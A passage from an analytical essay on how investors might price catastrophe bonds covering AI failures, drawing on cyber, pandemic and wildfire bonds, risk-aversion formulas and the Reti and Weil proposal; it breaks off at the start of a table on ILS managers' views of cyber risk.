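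The models' estimates are closest where there is the most data. Guy Carpenter found them fairly close on data theft, which has happened many times, and further apart on cloud failures. CyberCube's model predicts that a catastrophic cloud failure would cost about as much as a catastrophic ransomware attack, while Moody's gives the lowest estimate. This is discouraging for estimating AI risk, because the failure of a widely used AI model would be more like a cloud failure than a data theft. Guy Carpenter also found that the models did not yet properly cover accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage, which was caused by a faulty update, one of the most plausible ways for an AI failure to begin.

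No one can test these models against a real AI catastrophe either. Simon Heather of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, who contributed to Pain's report, notes that the models have converged over the years, partly because modelling firms adjusted them to match the insurance market's views. One firm used a panel of market experts to calibrate its loss estimates. Investors who set prices with these models are therefore relying partly on the market's own earlier opinion, and agreement between the models is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it seems.

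Investors have still bought more than $1 billion of cyber bonds, so a bond can sell without a precise or proven model. But cyber modellers had years of ordinary claims and several large incidents to work with, and AI modellers would have fewer of both.

### One spread and three estimates

Suppose an AI bond pays a 12% spread, and investors lose all their principal if a severe AI failure happens. Three modelling firms estimate the yearly chance of such a failure at 0.5%, 2% and 8%.

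| Yearly chance of total loss | Multiple | Spread minus expected loss | Chance of losing everything within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24 | 11.5% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 6 | 10% | 5.9% |
| 8% | 1.5 | 4% | 22.1% |

The bond is an extraordinary bargain under the first estimate, but under the last its multiple is below the market's recent average of 2.29 and matches that of the World Bank's riskier pandemic bonds.

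An investor who trusts all three firms equally should average the probabilities, which gives 3.5% and a multiple of about 3.4. Averaging the multiples instead would give 10.5 and make the bond look about three times as generous as it is. The most pessimistic firm's estimate accounts for more than three quarters of the 3.5%, so the result depends mainly on how much weight the investor gives that firm. Giving it only 10% and splitting the rest equally between the other two lowers the average to about 1.9% and raises the multiple to 6.2.

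It would take many years of experience to tell which firm's estimate is right. Many people have used general-purpose chatbots for about four years without a severe failure. The chance of four such years is 98% if the lowest estimate is right and 72% if the highest is right. An investor who initially trusted the three firms equally should lower the average estimate only from 3.5% to 3.1% after these four years. It would take almost 30 years without a failure to favour the lowest estimate over the highest by ten to one, and the technology would be very different by then.

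To earn the market's average multiple on a 12% spread, however, investors need only be confident that the expected loss is below about 5.2%, without knowing the exact figure. The three firms disagree even about whether it is below that level.

### What could replace a record of losses?

Scenarios are the easiest substitute. Experts describe a possible disaster, such as a week-long failure of a major AI model, and estimate the damage. In Pain's report, more than three quarters of the 11 insurers and reinsurers polled used scenarios, with rough probabilities or none, to decide how much cyber risk to accept. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has published a scenario in which an attack on a payment system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion. Scenarios like this help an insurer avoid taking on more risk than it can survive, but they are less useful for calculating an expected loss, which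 also depends on the probability of the disaster.

Experts could supply the missing probabilities, and the record of nuclear insurers is somewhat encouraging. Early insurers of nuclear plants estimated one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report from the same period estimated one in every 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, that means one serious incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that only the insurers' estimate was of the right order of magnitude. They credit this partly to the insurers' engineers and frequent inspections.

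A hundred nuclear reactors provide a hundred years of experience every year, and most of their accidents are separate. But one flaw in an AI model could affect all of the thousand businesses that use it, so they don't provide a thousand separate tests. People who forecast AI risk could build a track record on questions that resolve within months, such as how many AI lawsuits people will file, but that wouldn't prove they could tell a 0.5% yearly risk of catastrophe from a 2% one.

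Near misses would add information more quickly. Pain describes several from cyber risk. In 2017 a researcher stopped the WannaCry ransomware by finding a "kill switch" in it. The later SolarWinds attack may have reached 18,000 companies but cost insurers only about $90 million. It could have been far worse if the attackers had wanted to destroy systems rather than spy.

To turn near misses into an expected loss, a modeller must estimate what share of them become disasters. Suppose there are 20 serious AI near misses a year. If one in 4,000 becomes a disaster, the yearly risk is 0.5%. At one in 1,000 the risk is 2%, and at one in 250 it is about 8%. The same count of near misses is therefore consistent with all three estimates for the example bond.

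Modellers would also have trouble getting an accurate count of AI incidents and near misses. Airlines and their staff report safety problems through confidential systems, and insurers could organise something similar for AI. Trout and colleagues doubt that developers would voluntarily share near misses that could harm their reputation, so they want governments to require reporting of severe incidents. They also cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

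### Could audits make the risk priceable?

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a debate between writers who doubt that insurers can ever price the risks of the most advanced AI and others who think products such as cat bonds could cover them. The doubters point out that cyber insurance is still immature after two decades. Trout and colleagues reply, in effect, that insurers don't have to wait for losses, because they can test AI systems directly and use the scores in place of claims data.

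When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models, the results varied dramatically, although the models had similar abilities. This seems to have been mainly because some companies had better safeguards. An insurer that ran such a test would have good grounds for charging some companies more than others.

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor measures. Under the international standard ISO 42001, organisations must document how they check their AI systems, but there is no minimum score. The AI insurer AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, requires systems to pass outside tests every quarter, including tests for invented facts. Investors learn more from a test score than from a document, though Trout and colleagues are not neutral about this, since AIUC employs the lead author and two of the other authors. They cite an estimate that more than 500 firms in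 Britain offer AI assurance services, few if any of them with national accreditation for this work.

Even a very good test measures only part of the risk. It might show that attackers get past one system's safeguards in 10% of attempts and another's in 1%, but to estimate the expected loss, a modeller must also know how many people will attack each system and how much damage a successful attack will do. A system may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and a test of one system can't measure what will happen when thousands of agents interact.

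Reti and Weil's proposed Catastrophic Risk Index, the audited safety index that would set each developer's payments, has the same limitation. Suppose a developer improves its score from 60 to 80 and its spread falls from 12% to 9%. That cut is right only if the improvement reduced the risk by about a quarter. Fire insurers can compare their ratings of buildings and fire brigades with thousands of real fires, but nobody could yet check how many points on an AI index correspond to a given reduction in risk. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) likewise proposes that investors set prices by a system's expected impact and how predictably it behaves, which assumes that somebody can measure both.

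The index would still be useful for ranking developers. Investors would have to choose the starting spread by judgement, then adjust it up or down using the index.

Both sides of the debate are partly right, because they have different losses in mind. Audits and claims could soon make it possible to price common failures, such as a customer service agent that promises unauthorised refunds. Cat bonds cover rare and extreme losses, about which Trout and colleagues are much more cautious. They expect private markets to provide only limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. Insurers currently use exclusions, and limits in the tens of millions of dollars, to control the risk that many AI claims arrive at once, which suggests they don't trust their estimates of the worst losses.

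A narrow bond would be easier to model than a broad one. If a bond paid out only when a named AI provider was offline for several days, a modeller could at least start from the provider's record of shorter outages. The modeller would have much less data for a bond that covered any harm for which a developer was liable.

### When the developer knows more than investors

The sponsor of a hurricane bond knows more than investors do about the houses it insures, but not about next year's storms. A developer that sponsored an AI bond would know about failed safety tests, unreported near misses and plans for new products. It could also choose when to buy cover, perhaps just before releasing a model that worried its own staff.

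If investors cannot tell careful developers from careless ones, the careful ones could leave the market, a problem economists call adverse selection. Suppose careful developers have a 1% yearly risk of a total loss on their bonds, careless ones have a 5% risk, and there are equal numbers of each. The average risk is 3%, so investors who want a multiple of 2 ask for a spread of 6%. Careful developers would be paying six times their true risk and might decline. If they did, investors would hold only the careless developers' bonds and earn a multiple of 1.2. Once investors realised this, they would raise the spread to 10%, which would make the bonds even less attractive to careful developers.

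Audits would help even if they showed only which developers were careful, and not how risky the careful and careless ones were. Developers could also show their confidence by agreeing to pay part of any loss. Paying the first $50 million would cost a careful developer $500,000 a year on average and a careless one $2.5 million, so a careful developer would be more willing to agree. The contract could require developers to disclose serious incidents and to have each new model tested before the bond covered it.

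If a regulator required every developer to buy cover, careful developers could not opt out, though they could fairly complain about subsidising the others. Alternatively, an insurer with many AI customers could sponsor the bond, because it would have less inside knowledge than any one developer. It might still try to pass its worst policies to investors, so they would want it to keep a share of every loss.

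### Would protection make developers less careful?

An AI catastrophe bond could raise the chance of the failure it covers, whereas a hurricane bond has no effect on hurricanes. A developer with protection has less to lose from an accident and might spend less on preventing one, which insurers call moral hazard. An estimate of expected loss that ignored this would be too low.

Suppose a safety measure costs $1.5 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 4% to 2%. An uninsured developer would save $2 million a year on average, so the measure is worth buying. If a bond covers the whole loss at a fixed spread, the developer saves nothing until the bond ends and may not buy the measure. If the developer had to pay 20% of the loss, it would save only $400,000 a year on average, too little to justify the measure. If the spread fell by two points as soon as an auditor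 confirmed the measure, the developer would save the full $2 million a year.

The danger is much smaller if the bond covers only a small part of the damage. If the accident would cost the developer $1 billion and the bond paid $100 million, the safety measure would still save the developer $18 million a year in uninsured losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) similarly argues that moral hazard depends mainly on how much of the loss the insurer covers. The fairly small bonds that Reti and Weil propose would probably do little to make a rich developer less careful.

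Insurance could even make a developer with little money more careful. A start-up with only $20 million can't lose more than that, however much harm it does. Without insurance, the same safety measure would save it only $400,000 a year on average, so it would have little reason to pay $1.5 million for it. If the law required the start-up to buy $100 million of cover, and the measure reduced its spread by two points, it would save $2 million a year. Trout counts companies that can't pay for the harm they cause among the main cases where insurance might improve safety.

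These benefits depend on someone checking what developers do. Trout writes that insurers can encourage care in ways such as inspecting companies, setting safety conditions and refusing claims. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes discouraged care instead, by charging too little to win customers or by encouraging superficial compliance. Cat bond investors are less suited to this work than insurers, because each fund holds many bonds and has little reason to pay for inspections that also benefit a bond's other holders.

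Trout would prefer a single specialist insurer, ideally one that the developers own together, to cover catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI. The developers would then share the cost of each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to watch the others. The insurer could still sponsor a cat bond for its largest losses, and investors would benefit from its inspections as long as it kept enough of the risk to have a reason to inspect carefully.

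## What spread would investors ask for?

For an AI bond with an expected loss of 2%, investors might ask for a spread of about 5% to 13%. They would accept the lower figure if they saw the bond as an ordinary catastrophe bond that rarely loses money in a market crash. They would want the higher figure if they found the risk as unfamiliar as early cyber risk and thought half of severe AI failures would cause a crash. Reti and Weil expect 10% to 14%, which is plausible but towards the high end.

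Investors would ask for a spread that covers the average loss they expect, plus extra for the chance of losing money at a bad time, for not knowing the true risk, and for holding something hard to sell.

### The price of bad timing

An extra dollar is worth more to investors after a crash than before it, because they have fewer dollars left. So they will want a higher spread from a bond that loses money in crashes than from one that loses the same amount, equally often, in ordinary years. A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much higher:

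Spread = expected loss × [1 − q + q × (1 − x)^(−γ)]

- q is the share of AI failures that come with a crash.
- x is the share of the investor's wealth that the crash destroys.
- γ (gamma) measures risk aversion, or how quickly an extra dollar becomes more valuable as the investor gets poorer.

Suppose x is 30%, which is what an investor with three quarters of their wealth in shares would lose if shares fell by 40%. Suppose also that γ is 4. An investor with a γ of 4 would give up about 2% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that raised or lowered it by 10%, while someone with a γ of 1 would give up only 0.5%. The term (1 − x)^(−γ) is then 0.7^(−4), or about 4.2, so an extra dollar is worth about 4.2 times as much after the crash. The square brackets contain the average value of an extra dollar across all AI failures, with and without a crash.

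| Share of failures that come with a crash (q) | Spread on a 2% expected loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 3.6% | 1.8 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 2.6 |
| 100% | 8.3% | 4.2 |

A bond for one developer's liability might belong near the 10% row, and a bond for the failure of a widely used model near the 50% row. Bad timing would then add about 0.6 percentage points to the liability bond's spread and about 3.2 points to the model-failure bond's.

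The spread is also sensitive to γ and the size of the crash. If half of all failures come with a crash, the spread is 5.2% when γ is 4, 3.0% when γ is 2, and 9.5% when γ is 6. With γ at 4, the spread is 2.9% if the crash destroys 15% of the investor's wealth and 11.9% if it destroys 45%.

The formula is an approximation that treats every crash as equally bad and the bond as a tiny part of the investor's wealth. It also ignores the fact that the investor receives the spread in crash years too, when it is worth more. If a crash has a 2% chance each year, allowing for this lowers the 5.2% to about 4.9%.

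The calculation also simplifies by using wealth to measure how badly off investors are. Economists often use consumption (what people spend) instead, which usually falls by less. If investors cut their spending by only 10% in the crash, a bond that always failed in crashes would need a spread of about 3.0%, rather than 8.3%. Dieckmann (2011) applied the consumption approach to ordinary cat bonds in *A Consumption-Based Evaluation of the Cat Bond Market*. He found that their returns were significantly correlated with consumption and based his pricing model on that link.

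### Bonds that fail only in a crisis

The idea behind the formula goes back to the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu. In *Economic Catastrophe Bonds*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009) applied it to investments that look safe because they rarely lose money, but whose losses come only when the economy is in serious trouble.

Before the financial crisis, banks pooled the default risk of many companies and sold it in slices. The safest slices, which lost money only after the riskier ones had lost everything, earned top credit ratings because so many companies would rarely default at once. But a rating reflects only how likely an investment is to lose money and how much, not what else will be happening at the time.

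Coval and colleagues studied slices of an index covering 125 companies. They worked out the value of a dollar in a crash from the prices of S&P 500 options, some of which pay only if the S&P 500 falls a long way, so they didn't have to guess investors' risk aversion. They estimated that buyers of a top-rated slice could have earned four to five times the spread by taking a comparable risk in the options market. The result did not depend on the most extreme crashes, because the safest slices still looked too expensive when the researchers ruled out market falls of more than 60% over five years.

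Seo and Wachter read the same prices differently in *Do Rare Events Explain CDX Tranche Spreads?* They found that a model in which the chance of an economic disaster changes over time could explain the prices of both the safest slices and the options. If they are right, investors may not have been fooled. But both sides agree that a fair price depends on when the losses happen.

Coval and colleagues also prove that, among bonds with the same chance of default, the least valuable is one that defaults only in the worst economic conditions, so it is the cheapest to supply to buyers who look only at ratings. Cat bond investors could make a similar mistake by looking only at multiples. At the market's recent average multiple of 2.29, an AI bond with a 2% expected loss would pay about 4.6%. But if half of the failures came with a crash, investors would need 5.2% just to cover the expected loss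 and the bad timing.

Investors seem to have made this mistake with the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Class B had a spread of 11.5% and an expected loss of 7.74%. With x at 30% and γ at 4, that spread is high enough only if at most about 15% of the pandemics that trigger the bond coincide with a crash, and even then it includes nothing extra for doubts about the model. So the formula gives the spread a careful investor should ask for, but real investors might accept less.

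### What investors charge on existing bonds

Hurricanes have almost nothing to do with market crashes, so the formula implies that a hurricane bond should pay little more than its expected loss. But Artemis reports that the bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026 paid an average of 3.74 percentage points more than their expected loss.

Part of the difference pays for uncertainty, trading difficulties and managers' costs. Another part may reflect how few investors specialise in this market. If a bad hurricane would cost a specialist fund 20% of its assets, and its manager has a risk aversion (γ) of 4, the manager will value a dollar about 2.4 times as highly after the hurricane. That alone could explain a multiple of 2.4, even though the hurricane barely affects the stock market.

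Catastrophe bonds were unusually expensive for buyers in late 2026. Spreads fell in October to their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*) and fell again in November, despite a slight rise in the last week of the month (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*). Sponsors had been getting good terms all year. In the second quarter, 60 of the 70 classes of notes for which Artemis had full pricing data sold at a spread below the midpoint of the range first suggested to investors.

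Cyber bonds are the best guide to what investors charge for a new and poorly understood risk. *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets* (Pain, 2024) puts the average multiple on the first cyber bonds at more than 8, compared with about 4 for other risks that are hard to model, such as meteorites and volcanoes. The rating agency AM Best has since found lower multiples on cyber bonds, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. The table compares these figures with some for other bonds.

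| Bonds | Multiple |
|---|---|
| World Bank pandemic bonds, 2017 | 1.5 and 1.9 |
| All cat bonds, second quarter of 2026 | 2.29 |
| Property cat bonds, 2025 | 2.97 |
| Meteorites, volcanoes and similar risks | About 4 |
| All cat bonds, second quarter of 2023 | 4.82 |
| Chubb's cyber bonds | 6.7 in 2024, 5.4 in the latest deal |
| Beazley's cyber bonds | 10.5 to 11.3 in 2024, 5.1 to 8.5 in the latest deal |

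Chubb's multiple fell even though its latest bond adds up losses from several events, which AM Best would have expected investors to charge more for. AM Best thinks investors still want extra return for novelty, but that Beazley and Chubb have reduced it by being open about their customers, models and prices. A sponsor new to the market might not get such good terms.

These multiples slightly overstate how much more investors charge for cyber risk. Bonds with a low expected loss tend to have high multiples whatever they cover, because investors want a worthwhile spread even for a tiny risk. In the second quarter of 2026, some bonds with expected losses below 1% had multiples above 10. The riskiest bond had an expected loss of 13.09% and paid 26%, a multiple of 2. The first cyber bonds paid spreads of 9.25% to 13%, so their expected losses were mostly between 1% and 1.5%. Their multiples would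 probably have been lower if their expected losses had been 2%.

Pain interviewed people at about 25 organisations in the market to find out why cyber bonds were so expensive for sponsors. Investors found the losses hard to model and the policy wording inconsistent. After the CrowdStrike outage, some reportedly discovered that their bonds could cover accidents as well as attacks. Only 10 to 15 investors took part in the first deals, compared with as many as 30 to 40 for a typical natural catastrophe bond, which makes cyber bonds harder to resell. Investors also worried that a cyber disaster would lower the prices of many other assets, so the multiples on cyber bonds probably include some compensation for that risk.

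Investors sometimes accept a new kind of risk for little extra spread. In 2018 they bought the first two bonds that covered only wildfires, including PG&E's Cal Phoenix Re, at spreads only slightly higher than those on other bonds of similar risk. Pain suggests that they thought they understood how fires start and spread. The Camp Fire wiped out Cal Phoenix Re's investors soon afterwards. One loss doesn't prove that the bond was mispriced, but it does show that investors can lose money on a new risk they felt comfortable with. Investors are unlikely to feel that they understand AI failures as well as fires.

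Mortgage insurance-linked notes are more closely tied to the economy than any of these bonds. Mortgage insurers compensate lenders when home buyers default, and they sell the notes to pass on the losses from a severe housing slump. Such a slump usually comes with a recession, so investors know they could lose money at a bad time. Some accept that risk, though mostly those who already buy mortgage and corporate debt.

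They are less useful as a guide to prices. Artemis counted only one new deal in the first half of 2026 and none in the same period of 2025. Comparing their spreads directly with those of hurricane bonds would also be misleading. A note with an expected loss of 0.5% that always lost money in crashes would need a spread of about 2.1% to cover the expected loss and the bad timing of its losses. That is well below the average cat bond's 6.63%, but it is 4.2 times the note's expected loss. Coval and colleagues point out that highly rated corporate bonds also pay a lot relative to their expected losses, because they tend to default in the worst conditions.

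### Adding up the spread on an AI bond

The charge for uncertainty and illiquidity is the hardest part of the spread to estimate, so it is best to take a range from existing bonds. At the average multiple of 2.29, a bond with a 2% expected loss pays about 2.6 points more than that loss, which is the low estimate. At Chubb's latest multiple of 5.4, the same bond would pay a spread of 10.8%. If one in ten cyber disasters comes with a market crash, the expected loss and bad timing account for 2.6 points of that spread, leaving a high estimate of 8.2 points for everything else.

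| | One developer's liability, low charge | Widely used model, low charge | One developer's liability, high charge | Widely used model, high charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Bad timing | 0.6% | 3.2% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Uncertainty and illiquidity | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Spread | 5.2% | 7.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |

The first AI bonds would probably be closer to the high charge, since modellers know even less about AI failures than about cyberattacks. In this table, doubt about the model also raises the spread more than bad timing does. A sponsor who wanted a lower spread might therefore gain more from good data than from a trigger designed to avoid crashes.

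Uncertainty can raise the spread even for investors who are happy to use an average of several estimates. The investor with the lowest estimate will be keenest to buy, and a sensible buyer will wonder why everyone else is more worried. Uncertainty also increases the compensation investors would want for bad timing. If half of the failures came with a crash, expected loss and bad timing would together come to 9.0% in the earlier example of three modelling firms, whose estimates averaged 3.5%, compared with 5.2% for an expected loss of 2%.

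Slow lawsuits would increase the spread investors ask for to cover illiquidity. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a lawsuit that traps the principal for two years with no spread, and that investors could have earned an 8% spread elsewhere. They would lose income equal to 16% of their principal in 5% of years, or an average of 0.8% a year.

### Reti and Weil's price

Reti and Weil estimate an expected loss of 2%. They multiply it by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 and then add the expected loss again, which gives a spread of 10% to 14%. Investors usually define the multiple as the spread divided by the expected loss, which makes it 5 to 7 here. The historical range they cite from Artemis is roughly 2 to 5, so their spread is higher relative to that range than "4 to 6" suggests. Using 4 to 6 in the usual way would have given a spread of 8% to 12%.

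Reti and Weil's multiple is close to those on the latest cyber bonds, so the price is reasonable for a new risk. But they explain it only by the risk's novelty and the poor models of it. They discuss the likely fall in AI shares separately, as something that might put investors off, and do not raise the multiple to account for it.

Their $350 million to $500 million of cover follows from these spreads. They expect five developers to pay $50 million a year, which would support $500 million of collateral at a 10% spread or about $357 million at 14%. The average yearly payout would be 2% of the collateral, or $7 million to $10 million, so the developers would pay five to seven times what they could expect to get back.

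Reti and Weil do not say whether each developer would have its own bond or all five would share the $500 million in collateral, which affects the price. If they share it, and each has an independent 2% yearly chance of a failure that would use up the whole amount, the chance of at least one such failure is about 9.6% a year. A spread of 10% to 14% is then only 1.0 to 1.5 times the expected loss. For a shared bond to have an expected loss of 2%, each developer's yearly risk would have to be about 0.4%. With separate $100 million bonds, each developer's risk could be 2%, but each bond would cover only $100 million.

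At the same spreads, the $3 billion to $5 billion market that Reti and Weil hope for would cost developers between $300 million and $700 million a year. Split five ways, this would be $60 million to $140 million each, up from $10 million at the start. They expect the market to grow through regulation, more companies taking part and growing confidence among investors. Greater confidence could also lower the spread. At 6%, $5 billion of cover would cost $300 million a year.

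### The AI risk bond's pricing model

The designers of the AI risk bond take a more formal approach. Their investor has $1 and can put it in a safe asset, which returns r (say $1.04), or in the bond. The bond returns R if nothing goes wrong and zero if its trigger is met, which happens with probability p. The investor's satisfaction from having w dollars is 1 − e^(−aw), where a is another measure of risk aversion. With many investors competing, R settles where both choices are equally attractive:

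1 − e^(−ar) = (1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR))

The probability p depends on what investors believe about the AI system. The designers describe its effect on the world with a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which harmful results are negative and the trigger is far down the negative side. A developer can lower p by making the average effect, μ, more beneficial. As long as μ is above the trigger, making the system more predictable also lowers p, because it narrows the curve. Investors then accept a lower return, so cover is cheaper for safer and better-understood systems.

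The model sets the investor's other wealth to zero. Its designers justify this by noting that, under their satisfaction function, a fixed amount of extra wealth doesn't change the investor's choice. Wealth that varies independently of the AI failure doesn't change it either, because it affects both sides of the comparison equally. But if the failure also makes the investor's shares fall, the effects don't cancel out, and the model gives too low a spread.

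The size of the error can be seen by putting the other wealth back. Suppose an investor has $50, of which $1 could go into the bond, and a is 0.08 per dollar, which makes this investor about as cautious as one with a γ of 4. If p is 2% and the failure does not affect the other $49, the bond must return 2.2 points more than the safe asset when all goes well. If the failure always comes with a crash that costs the investor $15, the figure rises to 7.4 points. (This is a little below the earlier formula's 8.3% because, with the designers' function, investors do not become more sensitive to a given dollar loss as they get poorer.)

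The gap would also affect the audits the scheme depends on. Two systems that auditors judged equally beneficial and predictable would get the same price, even if one had a few hundred users and the other ran in half the world's banks. Investors would need another score for how widely businesses rely on a system and how hard it would be to replace.

### Would developers pay?

At a spread of 10% to 14%, a developer would pay $10 million to $14 million a year for $100 million of cover, for an average payout of $2 million. A company that could easily survive a $100 million loss would save money by paying for its own accidents. The AI risk bond's designers consider this objection because their bond, unlike ordinary insurance, does not gain from pooling many separate risks. They reply that the money would certainly be there when victims needed it, but a developer may not pay for that certainty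 unless someone requires it to.

If developers do have to set money aside, a bond can be a reasonable way to do it. Suppose a start-up whose shareholders expect a 15% return puts $100 million of its own money into escrow at 4%. This costs it $11 million a year in lost returns and $2 million for the average loss. The total of $13 million is about what the bond would cost. A large company whose shareholders expect 8% would pay only $6 million. The bond therefore suits developers that are short of money, though they are also the most likely to stop paying the spread after a failure.

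At least one company has paid this much for liability cover. PG&E's yearly premium for its wildfire bond came to 13.4% of the cover, near the top of Reti and Weil's range. Pain thinks the first cyber sponsors may also have accepted high prices to establish a source of capital they could use again. A large AI developer might also pay a high price, perhaps to show regulators that outsiders would bet on its safety.

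A law requiring AI developers to carry catastrophe cover could make them buy it at almost any price, but it would also weaken their bargaining position, since they could not refuse an expensive offer. The law could let them choose between a bond, ordinary insurance and their own money held in escrow. The cost of escrow would then limit what bond investors could charge.

### What a failed sale would show

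Reti and Weil argue that an AI bond would be informative even if nobody bought it, because failure to sell at a plausible price might mean the risk of an AI catastrophe is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. This is true, but a failed sale would be weak evidence because bonds can fail to sell for many other reasons.

Suppose a developer offers a spread of 10% and investors want 13.4%. The investors might agree with the developer that the expected loss is 2% but think that half of the failures would coincide with a market crash. Or they might think that only a tenth would, but that the expected loss is about 4%. The refusal would look the same to the developer in both cases, even though investors in the second case think a failure is about twice as likely.

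Prices in the rest of the market also change for reasons unrelated to the risk. A bond with a 2% expected loss would have needed a spread of about 9.6% at the average multiple of spring 2023, but only 4.6% three years later. A sponsor willing to pay 7% would have failed to sell that bond in 2023 but sold it easily in 2026. Nobody issued any cat bonds in the last quarter of 2008 because Lehman had collapsed.

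A rough calculation suggests that a failed bond sale would be only weak evidence of high AI risk. Suppose a regulator thinks high and low risk are equally likely. If the risk is high, a sale would fail 90% of the time. If it is low, a sale would still fail 60% of the time because of doubts about models, triggers and trapped money. After a failed sale, the regulator should raise the probability of high risk from 50% to 60%.

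A successful sale would not be very reassuring either. Investors wanted more of the pandemic bonds than the World Bank had planned to sell, and they lost their money less than three years later. A few investors can buy all of a small bond, so the most optimistic ones set its price.

Regulators could learn more by comparing similar bonds. If two developers sold bonds on the same day with identical triggers and terms, investors would charge mostly the same amount for novelty and illiquidity on both. A spread of 9% on one and 14% on the other would suggest that investors considered the second developer more dangerous, or its failures more likely to hurt the market. Regulators could also ask fund managers who refused to buy why they did so, since some may worry that they couldn't sell the bond later, while others may think the developer is reckless.

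### Disasters that no price can reflect

Even if the market worked perfectly, the spread would not include compensation for the risk of catastrophes after which nobody could collect, because Treasury bills would then be worth no more than the bond. Investors would ask for the same spread whether the yearly chance of an AI system destroying civilisation was 1% or zero.

The formula gives a very different answer for losses this extreme. With γ at 4, a dollar becomes 10,000 times as valuable to someone who has lost 90% of their wealth, and infinitely valuable to someone who has lost everything. But the dollar is valuable only if the safe asset still pays it and there is something to buy. If either condition fails, the charge falls to zero.

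The charge is therefore highest for disasters that stop just short of this point. If a crash destroyed 60% of an investor's wealth while Treasury bills still paid out, a dollar would be worth 39 times as much to that investor as before. A 0.2% yearly chance of losing the principal in such a crash would justify 7.8 percentage points of spread, more than the whole spread on the average cat bond. Trout and colleagues warn that a failure might become this serious if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, in which case a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output. After the attacks of September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

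Developers have no more reason than investors to pay for the worst outcomes, because a company that no longer exists can't be sued. A low spread on an AI bond could therefore mean that investors trusted a developer to avoid expensive accidents, but it wouldn't measure the risk that the developer's systems might one day cause human extinction.

Reti and Weil's safety index could partly fill this gap if its operator gave weight to tests for such dangers. A developer that did badly on them would pay a higher spread, even though its investors faced no greater risk of a loss they cared about. Investors would compete for the extra money by accepting a lower base rate. The index would then work like a tax on the most dangerous developers that made cover cheaper for the others. Someone other than the investors would have to decide how high to set that tax.

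## Which investors could hold an AI bond, and can they hedge it?

Hedge funds are the most natural buyers of an AI bond, because their investors do not expect them to avoid every risk linked to the stock market. Some specialist ILS funds would probably buy small amounts too, as several have done with cyber risk. The pension funds that invest in these ILS funds have less reason to want the bond, since they chose cat bonds for independent returns. Betting against technology shares, the hedge Reti and Weil suggest, would usually cost more than the bond pays.

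### What each investor is looking for

Institutions hire a specialist ILS manager to choose insurance risks rather than to judge the stock market. The manager's main worry is usually one enormous hurricane or earthquake. More than 70% of cat bond exposure depends on American wind and more than 45% on American earthquakes (many bonds cover both), according to figures from the investment firm Man Group in Artemis' *Cyber has potential to become the cat bond market's third 'peak peril'*. An AI failure has nothing to do with either, so an AI bond would diversify the manager's own fund.

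Specialists also want bonds they can resell. Johansmeyer, in *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital*, interviewed twelve ILS managers in 2023 and found that being able to resell mattered to eight of the ten for whom the question was relevant. Most cat bonds come to market under Rule 144A, an American rule that lets large institutions trade securities among themselves. Sponsors can also place bonds privately with a few investors, but these are often harder to resell. Beazley placed three private cyber bonds, worth $81.5 million in total, before its first Rule 144A deal. An AI developer might also start with private bonds, which would shut out some of the managers most used to this kind of risk.

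Pension funds supply much of the specialists' money. When Leadenhall managed $1.4 billion of ILS, $1.26 billion came from pension funds, according to Informa Insurance News 24's *Nearly all our ILS assets are pension fund money, investment manager claims*. EY's *property and casualty reinsurance sidecars scaling institutional capital* describes pension funds as seeking durable returns that have little correlation with other assets and suit their decades-long obligations. EY was writing about sidecars, which give investors a share of a reinsurer's business, but pension funds buy cat bonds for much the same reason.

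An AI bond could hardly do a pension fund serious harm. Suppose the fund keeps 2% of its assets with a specialist manager, who puts 3% of that money into AI bonds. If those bonds become worthless, the pension fund loses 0.06% of its assets. If half of its assets are in shares and shares fall by 30%, it loses 15%, or 250 times as much.

This doesn't make the bond good value. A dollar lost in a crash is just as costly to the fund whether the holding is large or small, so the fund should ask for the same spread per dollar. Its trustees may also have approved ILS as an uncorrelated investment, and a loss during a crash could make them doubt the whole allocation.

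Hedge funds mostly aim for high returns relative to the risk they take, and they can borrow, use options and bet on falling prices. Reti and Weil list them first among the natural buyers of cat bonds. Pain similarly thinks that new investment vehicles could bring cyber risk to investors more comfortable with uncertain odds, or with risks they cannot diversify away.

Hedge funds, however, are less dependable owners in a crisis. Many use borrowed money, and lenders may demand it back when markets fall. Hedge funds largely left the cat bond market in 2008. If they owned most of an AI bond, its price could fall sharply in any market crash, even one unrelated to AI.

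An investment firm can belong to more than one of these categories. Man Group is the world's largest publicly traded hedge fund manager, according to Bloomberg's *Man Group Sees Cyber Risk as ‘Peak Peril’ in Cat-Bond Market* (2025), and it also runs a UCITS cat bond fund (Artemis' *Man AHL launches awaited UCITS strategy, the Man Systematic Cat Bonds fund*). An AI bond might suit one of its funds but not another.

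### What managers did about cyber risk

Cyber risk shows how ILS managers treat a peril they suspect moves with financial markets. *Perception Shapes Reality* (Johansmeyer, 2024) reports interviews from spring 2023 with ten managers who together ran $49 billion, about 47% of the sector. Eight discussed whether cyber risk was correlated with financial markets.

| Manager's view of cyber risk | Managers | Assets they managed | Had traded cyber risk at their current firm |
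|---|---|---|---|
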